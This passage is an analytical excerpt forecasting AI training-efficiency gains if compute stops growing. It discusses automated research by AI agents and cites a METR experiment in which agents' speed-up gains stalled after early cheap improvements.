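If compute stops growing, the evidence supports only a wide range of forecasts for training efficiency. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain would make training 243 times as efficient, and a 1.5-fold gain would make it 7.6 times as efficient. The higher rate probably includes gains that came from growing compute, and the lower one comes from models much smaller than today's. Another architecture with a steeper scaling curve could raise either figure, but the past decade offers only one uncertain example, which is not enough to estimate how often such architectures appear.

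For automated research, a design that wins in well-tuned small models is a good candidate for a larger test, and Liu and colleagues' result makes it reasonable to expect some such gains to persist through a fiftyfold increase in compute. But the gains may not grow with scale, and agents may not keep finding them at the same rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an experiment by the research organization METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run.
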